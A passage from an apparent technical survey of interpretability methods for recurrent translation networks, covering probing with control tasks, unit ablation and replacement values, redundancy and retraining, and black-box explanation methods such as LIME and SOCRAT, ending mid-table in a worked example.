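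Italian is also the closest relative of French among the three, which could itself explain the result. To test this, Bisazza and Tump replaced every gender-marked word in the Italian training data with its masculine form and trained again. Translation scores rose slightly, from 32.6 to 33.2 BLEU, but the probe's accuracy on French gender fell sharply. Since the French input and nearly everything about the Italian stayed the same, the encoder must have learned gender mainly because the output required it, which is why Bisazza and Tump call the encoder "lazy".

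The target language affects how well the hidden state encodes sentence structure much less than how well it encodes gender. *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020) compares LSTM translators from English into Spanish, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, plus an English autoencoder, all trained on the same 11 million sentences from United Nations documents. Probes predicted each word's part of speech and the labels of the three phrases above it in the parse tree. On the phrase labels, the five translators differed by less than 2%, even though their BLEU scores ranged from 24.9 to 56.3. Translating into any of these languages requires knowing which words belong together, but only some require the gender of a French noun. The autoencoder did not consistently beat the per-word baseline on the phrase labels.

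To find which syntax the encoders missed, the same study compared the 50 sentences with the best phrase predictions to the 50 with the worst. Sixteen of the worst, but none of the best, left out a form of "to be" or set two noun phrases side by side, as in "Grant, the star baker". Infinitives, which are marked by "to", appeared in 26 of the best and 5 of the worst. The encoders therefore seem to rely on explicit markers of structure. The worst sentences were more than twice as long on average, which gives them more room for any construction, but length can't explain why they contained fewer infinitives.

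A conventional parser trained on the same labelled data was 7–9% less accurate overall than the recurrent networks, but it beat the translators' encoders by 9% on the 50 sentences where those encoders did worst. Some of this advantage comes from the selection, since other systems tend to look better on sentences chosen because one system failed on them. But the parser also did 6% better on these sentences than an LSTM trained directly on the labels, which suggests that recurrent networks have trouble with this kind of sentence.

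### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is trained on labels, so it may learn the property from those labels instead of finding it in the network. If the hidden state identifies the current word, a large enough probe can memorise a tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes memorise in this way. They probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read in both directions, rather than an encoder-decoder.

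Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45. If "dog" draws tag 17, it has tag 17 in every sentence. Nothing in the language predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

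| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 20 points on the meaningless one. Hewitt and Liang could shrink it to ten hidden units with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large MLP scored higher on random attachments (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

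Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). The first layer's small lead may come from making the word itself easier to recognise. The same doubt applies to the layer comparison by Belinkov and colleagues, who used an MLP with a hidden layer of hundreds of units and found differences of around a point.

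Bisazza and Tump found that probes on a translation model could score well by memorising words. They assigned a made-up yes-or-no property to a random half of the vocabulary, and probes predicted it from the word vectors with 86% accuracy (linear) and 98% (MLP). They then trained the probes on one half of the vocabulary and tested them on the other. With this split, probes on the word vectors predicted gender, number and tense no better than guessing the most common value, while probes on the LSTM states still predicted all three. Their evidence that the encoder computes these properties from context therefore does not depend on memorised words.

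Another remedy is to give the probe less to learn from. Zhang and Bowman trained MLP probes on all of their labelled data and then on 1% of it:

| Source of the tag | All probe data | 1% of probe data |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag of each word | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7 | 74.5 |
| Translator with attention, first layer | 95.9 | 92.9 |

With plenty of labels, an untrained network came within about two points of a translator, but with few labels it fell 18 points behind and did worse than the table of frequent tags. The translator's score barely changed with fewer labels, so its states must represent parts of speech in a form that a probe can learn from few examples. Probes also identified neighbouring words better from untrained networks than from trained ones, which fits the idea that probes on untrained networks memorise combinations of words. *Encodings of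 Source Syntax* similarly found that an LSTM trained from scratch on the probe's labels predicted phrases less accurately than a probe on a translator's encoder, so those labels alone were not enough to teach that LSTM as much syntax.

Control tasks have critics as well. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that prompts a language model. The probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the study, although other tests in the study indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random tags cannot be in the representation. A state that identifies the word contains enough to look up its tag, so control accuracy reflects the state as well as the probe. Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), some favour simple probes and others favour whichever probe performs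 best. A simple probe shows what is easy to extract, while the best-performing probe comes closer to showing everything the state contains, so the choice depends on the question.

### Information that the network does not use

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode information that their task does not require. They trained classifiers, including bidirectional LSTMs, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision, and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

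Probes predicted tense from the last hidden state with 78.44% accuracy for the past-tense network and 80.43% for the ordinary one, where chance is 50%. Much of this information came from word vectors taken from an earlier model. When training started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to 62.88% and 63.88%, still above chance and nearly equal.

They then built an artificial task in which only the first letter of each string mattered, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Probes predicted whether a string contained a c well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. Accuracy was lower for networks with smaller hidden states, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant information.

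This probably differs only in degree from the result for the lazy encoder, which largely dropped French gender once the output no longer needed it. A network can lose much of the information it doesn't need and still keep enough for a probe to beat chance. For translation models, a change in probe accuracy after a change in the task, as with the genderless Italian, is therefore better evidence of whether the network uses the information than a single high score is.

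Defenders of probing can reply that it is worth knowing what information is present in the hidden state, even without knowing whether the decoder uses it. Ravichander and colleagues point out that this matters to anyone who wants to reuse the states for another task. It can also help locate an error, as with the doctor's mistranslated status. And a probe can show researchers which direction in the hidden state to change when they test whether the decoder uses the information.

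### When to trust a probe

Recent work, mostly on transformers, has kept both objections and made the checks stricter. *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that a probe's accuracy can be interpreted only relative to a declared control. It requires two controls, a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences in the data. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the hidden state has added nothing beyond those surface differences.

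Controls also need to match the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different points in a model's written reasoning, where a probe could score well just by telling early states from late ones. The study therefore trains control probes on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat their controls. The same check would suit recurrent translators, whose states carry a running count of words. A probe for any property more common near the start of a sentence could use that count.

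Some probes pass such tests easily. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), small networks, including a state-space model, track facts such as whether a running count is odd or even. Probes read these facts with at least 99.97% accuracy, while control probes trained on label sequences shuffled between inputs stayed at 50%. Ordinary language rarely gives such clean results, and *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry* (2025) warns that accuracy often varies sharply with the random starting point or the dataset. Differences of a point or less, including several between layers and target languages, are therefore hard to trust without repeated runs. Bisazza and Tump repeated each experiment with five vocabulary splits, and *Encodings of Source Syntax* uses 20 probes for each combination of target language and label.

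None of these checks shows whether the network uses the information a probe recovers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measures both recovery and use in four transformers. In one of them, Qwen3 14B, probes often recovered which broader category a concept belongs to, but changing the corresponding directions only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

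A network can also use information that probes largely miss. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in vision transformers that count objects, replacing some middle-layer states changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from those states. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one, whereas *Excess Separability* treats it as weak evidence of absence, because a failed linear probe rules out only one form of storage at one place in the network. The vision result supports the more cautious interpretation.

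## Removing or changing hidden units

Probes can't show whether a network uses the information in a hidden unit, so researchers also change the unit's activation while the network runs and see what happens to the output.

Removing a unit can show whether the decoder uses it, which activations alone may not reveal. Suppose that two encoder units, A and B, are both 1 on past-tense verbs and 0 on present-tense ones, and that the decoder scores the past-tense translation of a verb as 3A + 0B. Every plot, correlation and probe gives the same result for A as for B, however many sentences the researcher collects. But setting A to 0 on a past-tense verb lowers the score from 3 to 0, while setting B to 0 changes nothing. In this example, the researcher could also learn this from the weights, 3 and 0. In a real translator, a unit affects the output through attention, gates and every later decoder step,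 so no single weight shows its effect, and researchers have to intervene to measure it.

### Erasing one piece at a time

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, turned the idea into a general procedure. They erase one piece of a trained network's representation, run the network again and measure how much its score for the correct label drops. The piece can be a dimension of a word vector, a hidden unit or a whole input word. They erase a dimension or a unit by setting it to zero.

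Let P be the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and let S = −log P. S is 0 when the network is certain of the right answer, and it grows as P falls. The importance of dimension d is the relative change in S, averaged over examples e:

I(d) = average over e of [S(e without d) − S(e)] / S(e)

The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, but its reported scores don't fit that version. Because S is never negative, the printed formula can't give a score above 1, and it gives negative scores to the pieces that matter most. The reported scores reach 104 for the most important words and never fall below −1, which fits the range of the formula above. Defining S as log P would not resolve the mismatch, because the sign change cancels in the ratio.

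For example, suppose erasing a word lowers P from 0.8 to 0.4. The loss S rises from 0.223 to 0.916, so the word's importance is (0.916 − 0.223) / 0.223 = 3.1. If erasing the word had instead raised P from 0.4 to 0.8, its importance would be (0.223 − 0.916) / 0.916 = −0.76, which means the loss fell by about three quarters.

Li and colleagues tested dimensions and hidden units in feed-forward networks, not recurrent ones. The networks had two layers of 50 tanh units and predicted labels such as a word's part of speech from 50-dimensional word vectors. A few input dimensions accounted for most of the importance, and some mattered for several tasks. In higher layers, importance was lower and more even, so the decision depended less on any one unit. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, also evened out the importance of the input dimensions. This makes sense because a network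 can't rely on a dimension that may be missing.

The tests on words did use recurrent networks, though these were classifiers with no decoder. A plain RNN, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM graded sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, with accuracies of 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6%. These are some of the scores that Li and colleagues report, averaged over the test sentences that contain each word:

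| Erased word | Plain RNN | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| masterpiece | 3.3 | 32 | 104 |
| greatest | 0.7 | 5.6 | 9.5 |
| worst | 1.0 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| disaster | 0.02 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| hated | 4.3 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| love | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Li and colleagues suggest that gates help the LSTMs focus on words that express sentiment. But the measure divides by the original loss, which is close to zero when a network is nearly certain, so more confident networks tend to get higher scores. If P starts at 0.99, a fall to 0.35 gives a score of 104. The same proportional fall from 0.8, to 0.28, gives a score of 4.7. Some of the difference between the networks may therefore come from how confident they were before the erasure.

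Words with negative scores mislead the network. The bidirectional LSTM's lowest score, −0.90, was for "revelatory" in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The network also did better without "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" and without "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In each case, a word that usually signals one opinion appears in a sentence that expresses the other. A list of such words gives developers specific errors to fix, which few methods for reading activations do.

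To study phrases, Li and colleagues trained a second network to change a classifier's decision by removing as few words as possible. Its reward was 1 divided by the number of words removed if the decision changed, and 0 otherwise. On hotel reviews, it had to remove more words to change the decision of a bidirectional LSTM than to change the decision of a network with attention. With the LSTM, it also sometimes deleted passages about an unrelated aspect of the hotel.

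*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) tested word-importance scores on the bidirectional LSTM from Li and colleagues by removing up to three words per sentence in order of importance. Scores from erasing single words did about as well as two more elaborate methods and better than gradient-based methods, which estimate the effect of very small changes to the input. The test favours erasure, though, because it also measures the effect of removing words.

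### Ranking the units of a translator

Bau and colleagues ran the main ablation study on recurrent encoder-decoders. They wanted to find important units without deciding in advance what the units should represent. They hypothesized that separately trained translation models learn similar properties, so a unit with close counterparts in other networks is probably important.

They trained 18 LSTM encoder-decoders with attention on documents from the United Nations. The networks translated from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, or copied the English. There were three networks for each of these six tasks, each trained on a different set of 500,000 sentences. All had two layers of 500 units, and the study looked at the top layer of the encoder. It ranked units in four ways:

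| Ranking | How it scores a unit | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | The unit's highest correlation with any unit in any other network | Properties that are strong in at least two networks |
| MinCorr | The unit's best correlation in each other network, taking the lowest of these | Properties that many networks share |
| LinReg | How well a weighted sum of all the units in another network predicts it | Properties that other networks may spread over many units |
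| SVCCA | Scores directions (weighted combinations of units) by how well they correlate between two networks | Properties spread over several units in both networks |

For example, suppose one unit's best matches in two other networks have correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, and another unit's best matches have correlations of 0.7 and 0.6. MaxCorr ranks the first unit higher (0.9 against 0.7), but MinCorr ranks the second higher (0.6 against 0.3).

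To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues ran the encoder over the whole sentence, set the chosen units to zero in the encoder state of every source word, and then ran the decoder. If they had zeroed the units during encoding, each change would have spread to other units at the next step through h_(t-1). Zeroing them afterwards measures only the direct effect on the decoder and leaves out whatever the units contribute inside the encoder.

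In an English–Spanish network, erasing the top 50 units under any of the three single-unit rankings lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 to 3. Directions mattered even more than units, since removing just the top five SVCCA directions lowered BLEU by 15 points. MaxCorr also separated damaging from harmless erasures in the other language pairs. The rankings correctly predicted which erasures would do more damage without using grammatical labels or translation scores.

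Many of the top units tracked simple properties of the input. In the English–Spanish network, a word's position in the sentence explained 92% of the variance of unit 464, and its identity explained 94% of the variance of unit 260. MaxCorr and MinCorr tended to find units that tracked position, while LinReg and SVCCA more often found units that tracked word identity. Bau and colleagues suggest that position is simple enough for a few units to represent, whereas information about the current word is spread over many.

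The tense unit from the English–Arabic network correlated with units in the French and Spanish networks, at up to 0.69 in absolute value. The best match was weaker in the Chinese networks (0.51) and the copying networks (0.33). This fits Bisazza and Tump's finding that an encoder learns mainly what the output requires, since Chinese verbs do not usually mark tense and copying does not require identifying it.

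Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, predict which units are important without comparing networks. They take a single cell out of a trained LSTM, feed it an input that jumps suddenly or follows a sine wave, and measure the size of its response to guess how much the cell contributes. Ablation showed that some of these measures find cells that matter. The tests used LSTMs for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and modelling stock prices, not translators.

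### Changing tense, number and gender

A fall in BLEU shows that a group of units matters for translation, but not what each unit contributes. Bau and colleagues therefore tried to change one property of a translation and leave the rest alone. For the English–Spanish network, the procedure was:

1. Label the tense, number or gender of words in the English and Spanish sentences, and use an alignment program to match each English word to its Spanish translation.
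2. For every encoder unit, measure how well its activation on the English word predicts the property of the matching Spanish word. Pick the best one or several units.
3. Encode a sentence, set those units to a new value, α, at the chosen word, and run the decoder.
4. Count a success if the Spanish word that now matches the English one has the desired property.

The new value is

α = μ_1 + β(μ_1 − μ_2)

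where μ_1 is the unit's average activation for the original property, μ_2 is its average for the desired one, and β sets the strength of the change. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a unit averages −0.9 on past-tense verbs and −0.1 on present-tense ones. To turn past into present, β = 0 gives −0.9, the usual value for the past. β = −1 gives −0.1, the usual value for the present, and β = −2 overshoots to 0.7.

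| Change | Units altered | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

At the best success rate for tense, the score fell by about 2 BLEU points, so most of each translation survived. Of 1,225 past-tense verbs, 820 became present, 85 stayed in the past, and 311 no longer matched any Spanish word with a tense. When the change was from present to past, 42% of the verbs no longer matched a tensed word and 8% kept their tense. Changing one unit out of 500 was usually enough to disturb a verb's tense, but not always enough to produce the desired one.

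Number and gender were harder to change than tense, and altering more than five units did not help. Bau and colleagues suggest that these properties are spread over more units. The difficulty with gender may also come from Spanish vocabulary. A verb has forms for both tenses, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so the decoder has to find a different noun. In one successful case, the feminine "cuestiones" became its masculine synonym "temas". Where Spanish has no suitable synonym, the change will fail even if a single unit carries gender. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence about how the encoder stores gender.

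The size of the change also matters. In a translation of "The interested parties", setting a number unit to 0.125 changed "Las partes interesadas" into the correct singular "La parte interesada". Setting it to 0.5 produced "Gran útil", which is singular but meaningless.

For some of their tense examples, which they describe as cherry-picked, they set the tense unit to far larger values: −20 for French, 10 for Arabic and −50 for Chinese. An LSTM's hidden state is a gate value multiplied by a tanh, so it always lies between −1 and 1, and no input could produce these activations. The examples show that the decoder responds to extreme values of the unit, but not that the unit's ordinary variation decides the tense.

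### Choosing the replacement value

Setting a unit to 0, the usual way to ablate it, does not always remove the information it carries. In the same examples, setting the tense unit to 0 in Spanish changed "apoyó" ("supported") to "apoya" ("supports"). This made the sentence present tense but did not remove tense from it.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two effects that ablation can have. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network process the input as if it were a different one or puts the network in a state it never reached in training. Researchers who want to know how much a unit matters usually want to measure deletion, but the damage they observe includes both effects.

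Shi and colleagues trained a small copying network in which, by their reading, one unit holds the number of letters still to be written, as a negative number. If they are right, setting that unit to zero after encoding would change the stored length to zero rather than delete it, and the network would stop at once, as if the string were empty.

The table compares four common replacements, assuming that string lengths from one to nine letters are equally common and that the unit alone determines the output's length. The figures follow from these assumptions, not from experiments.

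| Ablation | Replacement value | Average error in output length |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.0 letters |
| Mean | The unit's average over all inputs, here −5 | 2.2 letters |
| Resample | The unit's value on another input chosen at random | 3.0 letters |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage, here also −5 | 2.2 letters |

In every row, the decoder has lost all information about the length of its input, but the damage varies between rows by more than a factor of two.

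Li and Janson propose optimal ablation as the standard. They replace a unit's activation with the constant that minimises damage, defined as the average difference between the predictions of the ablated and the original network. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. Even if the replacement is random, its expected damage is an average of the damage from different constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best one. The best constant removes as much information about the input as any of these replacements, so any damage beyond the minimum must be spoofing.

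Spoofing was large in GPT-2 small, a transformer, when it completed sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as substituting the mean. By this measure, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from the value zero rather than from the missing information.

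However, the best constant depends on the test data. If nine out of ten test sentences are in the past tense, the best constant for a tense unit will be close to its usual value for past-tense sentences. The ablated network will then get most sentences right, and the unit will look unimportant even if it determines the tense of every verb. Optimal ablation measures how well a network can do without a unit, which can differ from how much the unit influences the output.

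Researchers often describe setting a unit to zero as harsher than replacing its activation with the mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual reason, that zeroing even an irrelevant part of a transformer can push later parts outside their normal range. In its experiments, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the removed ones were set to zero rather than to their means. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than using the mean in image-recognition networks. This may be because units in such networks are often exactly zero on ordinary inputs.

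Whether zeroing a unit does similar damage to replacing it with its mean seems to depend mostly on how far the unit's usual values are from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods in seven transformers. In five of them, average activations were very close to zero, and the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) also found close agreement. At its main setting, the correlation was 0.97 for large components and 0.80 to 0.86 for individual neurons, and its conclusions were the same with either method.

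These results come from transformers, but the same check is easy to do in recurrent networks. Before zeroing a unit in a recurrent translator, a researcher should look at its average and spread. An LSTM unit can take both positive and negative values, but a particular unit may rarely be near zero. The length unit in the copying network, for example, is always negative after encoding. Bau and colleagues zeroed groups that included units tracking position, so some of the 15-to-20-point drop may come from giving every word the same false position.

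Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They take two inputs that differ in a single property, and call the midpoint between the unit's two values m and the difference between them Δ. A dose λ sets the unit to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

At λ = 1 the unit keeps its original value, at −1 it takes its value from the other input, and at 0 it sits halfway between them. The made-up tense unit has a value of −0.9 for the past and −0.1 for the present, so the midpoint is −0.5 and Δ is 0.8. Zeroing it on a past-tense verb is a dose of −1.25, a larger change than replacing the past-tense value with the present-tense one. For a unit that takes the values −0.4 and 0.4, zeroing is a dose of 0, halfway between the tenses. Two studies that both report "zero ablation" may therefore have made very different changes.

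Interchange interventions take the replacement from a real input that the researcher chooses, so they avoid impossible values for the unit itself.

### Comparing the damage with a control

Removing enough units will harm any network, whatever the units do, so a fair test compares the chosen units with others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* set the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical pattern to a typical value, which lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the damage did not depend on choosing the responsive units.

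Li and Subramani build the comparison into their measure of how necessary a set of parts is:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / original accuracy

The random set has the same size and mix of parts as the chosen set. If a network scores 90% when intact, 60% without the chosen parts and 80% without the random ones, the necessity of the chosen parts is (80 − 60) / 90, or about 0.22. Using the full 30-point drop from the intact score would overstate their effect by half, since removing random parts also lowers the score by 10 points.

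Bau and colleagues compared the top of each ranking with the bottom, which also keeps the number of units equal. The gap of more than 12 points is too large to come from lost capacity alone. But the bottom units ranked low because they have no close counterparts elsewhere, so they are not a random sample. Removing fifty random units would probably lower the score by more than 2 to 3 points, so the advantage over chance is smaller than the gap.

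Parts can also be important without being specific to a task. Li and Subramani identified the parts of five transformers that mattered for each of six tasks, such as addition and answering science questions. With one method of choosing whole layers and attention heads, removing a task's parts hurt performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's parts did. With individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points, but different examples of the same task had few important neurons in common. A large BLEU loss likewise doesn't show that the removed units are specialized, since every sentence might need them.

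Average scores can hide a unit that matters greatly for only a few inputs. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit from an image-recognition network tended to lower accuracy on a few kinds of image, with little effect on overall accuracy. A translation network might likewise have a unit that affects only questions or only quotations. Removing it would hardly change the BLEU score of a large test set, so a researcher would have to score those sentences separately to detect the effect.

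### Redundant units and retraining

Ablation can also make a unit look less important than it is. Suppose two units both encode the tense of a verb and the decoder needs only one of them. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so someone who tests one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both destroys the tense. This is one reason to erase units in growing groups, as Bau and colleagues did, but a network with 500 units has 124,750 pairs to test and far more groups of three or four.

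Other parts of a network can also offset the effect of removing a unit. Researchers have often seen this in transformers, where later components appear to compensate when an earlier one is removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of these components were already counteracting the earlier one before the removal. For example, if a unit adds 5 to the score of the correct answer and a later unit subtracts 2 in response, removing the first unit also removes the subtraction. The score falls by only 3, so the ablation understates the first unit's contribution of 5.

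They tested this by changing the dose gradually in four language models that judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on when the original fails should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the later component's contribution changed roughly in a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the later component contributes independently of the earlier one, and γ measures how strongly the two are linked. Of the 81 later components that the change could reach, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those counteracted the earlier component. An LSTM decoder could also contain such opposing units, but these results come from transformers on one kind of task.

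Retraining introduces a different kind of recovery. In the feed-forward taggers of Li and colleagues, one dimension of the GloVe word vectors, number 31, had by far the highest importance on almost every task. They removed it and trained the networks again, and dimension 26 became dominant. They then removed both and retrained once more:

| Task | All dimensions | Without 31 | Without 31 and 26 |
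|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (accuracy) | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.914 |
| Named entities (accuracy) | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| Sentiment of a word (accuracy) | 0.857 | 0.818 | 0.860 |
| Word frequency (error) | 0.349 | 0.355 | 0.413 |

Part-of-speech tagging did not get worse, so the task didn't require dimension 31, even though the original network relied on it. Li and colleagues say that performance does not drop, which is true of every task in the study except predicting how common a word is, where the error rose by 18%. This makes sense because the values of both dimensions correlate with word frequency. Retraining seems to have replaced most uses of these dimensions, but not the information they carried most directly.

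A similar dispute concerns the "sentiment neuron" in a recurrent language model. Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on millions of Amazon reviews and gave this name to a single unit that predicted whether a review was positive. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained classifiers on the LSTM's final cell state with and without that unit.

| Input to the classifier | Stanford reviews | IMDB reviews |
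|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

On the Stanford reviews, classifiers trained on 100 random units also beat the sentiment neuron more often than not. The sentiment neuron is therefore a very good summary of information that many other units also carry. But Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the input to a new classifier, not from the language model while it was writing text, so their result doesn't show whether the language model relies on that unit.

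Small subsets of neurons can be sufficient in other recurrent networks too. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) selected 368 of the 3,072 neurons in the language model ELMo and retrained a part-of-speech classifier on them. Its accuracy was 96.07%, compared with 96.45% for all the neurons.

Recurrent translators also work without many of their weights. See, Luong and Manning (2016), in *Compression of Neural Machine Translation Models via Pruning*, removed the smallest weights from a four-layer English–German LSTM with attention. Removing about 40% of its more than 200 million weights had little effect on translation. After they removed 80% and retrained the rest, the BLEU score was 20.91, slightly above the original 20.48. At 90%, the score was 20.13. *To prune, or not to prune* (2017) likewise found no loss at 80% and a loss of about 0.6 points at 90% in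 a different LSTM translator.

These studies removed weights, which could leave a unit in place with fewer connections, and they chose the weights least likely to matter. Removing 40% of the weights can therefore do less harm than erasing a well-chosen 10% of the encoder's units. See and colleagues also found that higher layers were more important than lower ones. This is compatible with the low scores for single units in the higher layers of Li and colleagues' taggers, because a layer can be essential even if each of its units is replaceable.

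When units are ablated without retraining, the damage reflects how much the existing network relies on them, plus any spoofing (errors introduced by the replacement values themselves). Retraining after the ablation shows whether the remaining parts can learn to do the job. To explain why a translation network produced a particular sentence, a researcher needs the result without retraining, because a retrained network may reach the same translation in another way.

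## Explaining the network from its inputs and outputs alone

Probing and ablation require a copy of the network. Black-box methods need only sentences and their translations, so they work just as well on a commercial service, an older phrase-based system or a human translator.

Black-box methods are also useful when a network's internals are available. Users see only the translations, so if a system translates every doctor as a man, the error matters to them whether it comes from one unit, a thousand units or the training data. The explanations refer to words, so researchers don't have to work out what a particular hidden unit represents. And if the system always translates the same sentence in the same way, any difference in the translation after a researcher changes one input word must be caused by that change.

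### Explaining a single number

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, made this case for classifiers. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), deletes random words from a text to make many variants, often thousands, and records the classifier's probability for each one. It then fits a simple linear model g that predicts the probability from the words that remain, by minimising

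Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / r²)

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for variant z, D is the distance between the variant and the original text x, and r sets how quickly distant variants lose influence. A variant at distance r counts 0.37 times as much as the original. LIME also limits how many words can have a weight in g, so a person can read the result. The explanation is local, meaning it describes the classifier only near x.

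One classifier explained with LIME sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

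LIME explains a single number, but a translation is a sequence of words, and its length and wording may change with each variant of the source. Explaining every output word separately would give ten explanations for a ten-word translation, with perhaps a hundred weights in all. Deleting words at random also produces broken sentences, and how the network translates these may reveal little about how it translates normal ones.

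### From one number to a whole translation

*A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) introduces SOCRAT (structured-output causal rationalizer), a method that produces groups of input and output words that depend on each other.

The method begins with a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a sentence into a probability distribution over vectors and can turn any vector back into a sentence. This one was also a recurrent encoder-decoder, made of GRUs and trained on 10 million English sentences. For a sentence x, the encoder gives a mean vector μ and a spread s. The program draws vectors from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread αs, where α is a scale factor, and the decoder turns each vector into a sentence. Training with random noise makes nearby vectors decode to similar sentences, whereas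 in an ordinary autoencoder a small change to the vector can produce an unrelated sentence.

The black box then translates every variant, usually 50 or 100 of them. For each word y_j of the original translation, SOCRAT fits a logistic regression that predicts whether y_j appears in the translation of a variant x̃:

P(y_j appears) = sigmoid(θ_j · φ(x̃))

The vector φ(x̃) has one entry for each word of the original sentence, which is 1 if the variant contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. The weight θ_ij measures how strongly the presence of input word i raises the chance of output word j. The regression is Bayesian, so each weight comes with a margin of error. Every weight starts from a positive value, so a word that almost never appears in the variants will keep a weight near that value, with a wide margin of error.

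This small example uses the sentence "Students said they looked forward to his class". The autoencoder produced the English variants, but the German translations are made up. To keep the arithmetic short, the regression for "Unterricht" (class) uses only three input words, with made-up weights of 4 for "class", −1 for "Students" and −1 for "forward".

| Variant | German translation | θ · φ | Probability of "Unterricht" |
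|---|---|---|---|
| Students said they looked forward to his class | Studenten sagten, sie freuten sich auf seinen Unterricht | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Students said they looked forward to his history | Studenten sagten, sie freuten sich auf seine Geschichte | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0.12 |
| Producers said they looked forward to his cities | Produzenten sagten, sie freuten sich auf seine Städte | −1 | 0.27 |
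| You felt they looked forward to that class | Du spürtest, sie freuten sich auf diesen Unterricht | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.95 |
| Students said they can go to that class | Studenten sagten, sie können in diesen Unterricht gehen | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.95 |
| Students said they looked around to his class | Studenten sagten, sie sahen sich in seinem Unterricht um | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.95 |

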